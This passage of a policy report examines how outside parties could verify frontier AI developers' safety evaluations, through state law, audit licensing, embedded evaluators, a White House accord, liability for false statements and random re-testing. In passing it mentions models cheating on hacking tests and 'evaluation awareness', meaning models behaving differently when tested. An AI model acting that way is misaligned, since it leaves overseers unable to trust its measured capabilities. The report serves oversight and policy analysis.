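Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the stricter duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Only a handful of models exceed that number of calculations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The duties also apply to developers outside Illinois if people in the state can use their models.

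Cooley (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages AI risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This improves on self-attestation, but a compliance audit is not a second test of the model. An auditor could presumably confirm that a developer ran every hacking test it had promised without noticing that all of them were too weak.

Other governments are still at the proposal stage. A bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress would have the federal government license organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has passed a law telling state officials to study a similar system. Licensing could make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly auditor if the regulator removes bad auditors.

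### Promises by the developers

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as employee-like access to how the companies train, evaluate and deploy their models. The promises are voluntary, and the companies can decide much of what that access means in practice.

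Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise by 15 October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this kind of access and was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. CNA reports that METR's six staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public, but cannot veto METR's findings. SecureBio has less access and needs approval to publish. METR's November study of research speed was a separate project that began earlier.

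The White House accord covers more companies but is less demanding. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The outsider judges whether the controls work, so the accord does not necessarily require anyone to verify published evaluation results.

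The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or single testing method. Desai objects that it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence requires. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one hired a demanding evaluator and the other gave a former consultant a very narrow assignment.

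On 3 December 2026, the companies and administration officials agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has acted, but not whether its auditor does good work.

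The federal government might examine some models itself. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary system for the government to review advanced models before release. PPC Land reports that the order allows 30 days for this, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The White House task force may also recommend mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. These reports would come after something went wrong, but they could show that an earlier evaluation missed a problem.

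### Combining liability with checks

A signed, specific statement would make fraud easier to prove. The developer in the hacking example could state which version of the model it tested, how many attempts it allowed, what tools it provided, how it scored cheating, and whether it had run any similar test with a worse result. A court can decide whether each statement is true even if experts disagree about how dangerous the model is. The contractor's yearly cybersecurity affirmation works similarly, although it covers 110 requirements at once.

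Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would also require developers to state the assumptions behind their tests, such as that the tests adequately elicited the model's abilities. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. An honest developer might therefore have to write that it does not know how much more the model can do, which would be less reassuring than a score of 2 out of 50 but more useful.

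Under Apollo's proposed design, embedded outside evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's stated safety claims. The developer would then have less room to answer a bad finding by saying it had meant something else.

Good records make the statements checkable. A developer could log every test before running it and keep the results, the settings and a copy of the tested model. If it then suppressed a test, the log would show a gap or an entry that was never reported, and an employee could point to that instead of relying on memory. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for part of this record, covering who did the evaluation, its scope and methods, and what access the evaluators had. Records alone would not deter a developer that expected nobody to read them, and storing a copy of a dangerous model creates a security risk.

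A legislature could give insiders a reason to read companies' safety statements by offering them a share of the penalty for any false one, whether or not the government had bought the model. The penalty would have to be large, because 20% of a $1 million fine is only $200,000, which may not be enough for an employee who stands to lose a career and valuable shares. Bigger rewards would probably also attract some weak claims. Rewards would not help with evaluation awareness or weak elicitation unless an employee had noticed the problem and the company had ignored it.

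Random re-testing can find honest errors as well as lies. Suppose a developer reports 20 results for each new model, and an outside team re-tests 5 of them, chosen at random, before the release. If one result is badly wrong, the team has a 25% chance of choosing it. If the developer releases four models a year with one bad result each, the chance of catching at least one is about 68%. Re-testing 10 results each time would raise that to about 94%.

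These figures assume that the outside team recognises a bad result when it re-tests one, which is more likely for big errors. If a developer reports that its model finds 96% of defective brackets, and the model finds only 88% of 200 new defects in a re-test, that would be strong evidence of a problem, whereas 94% could easily be bad luck. The team should also use its own methods, since repeating a weak test exactly would only reproduce the weak result.

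A mistake about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could be so harmful that an outside team should test for this every time. For claims about how accurately the model summarizes documents, random checks and the threat of liability might be enough. Re-testing cannot reveal a result that the developer never reported, so it works best alongside complete records and an employee who is willing to say that something is missing from them.
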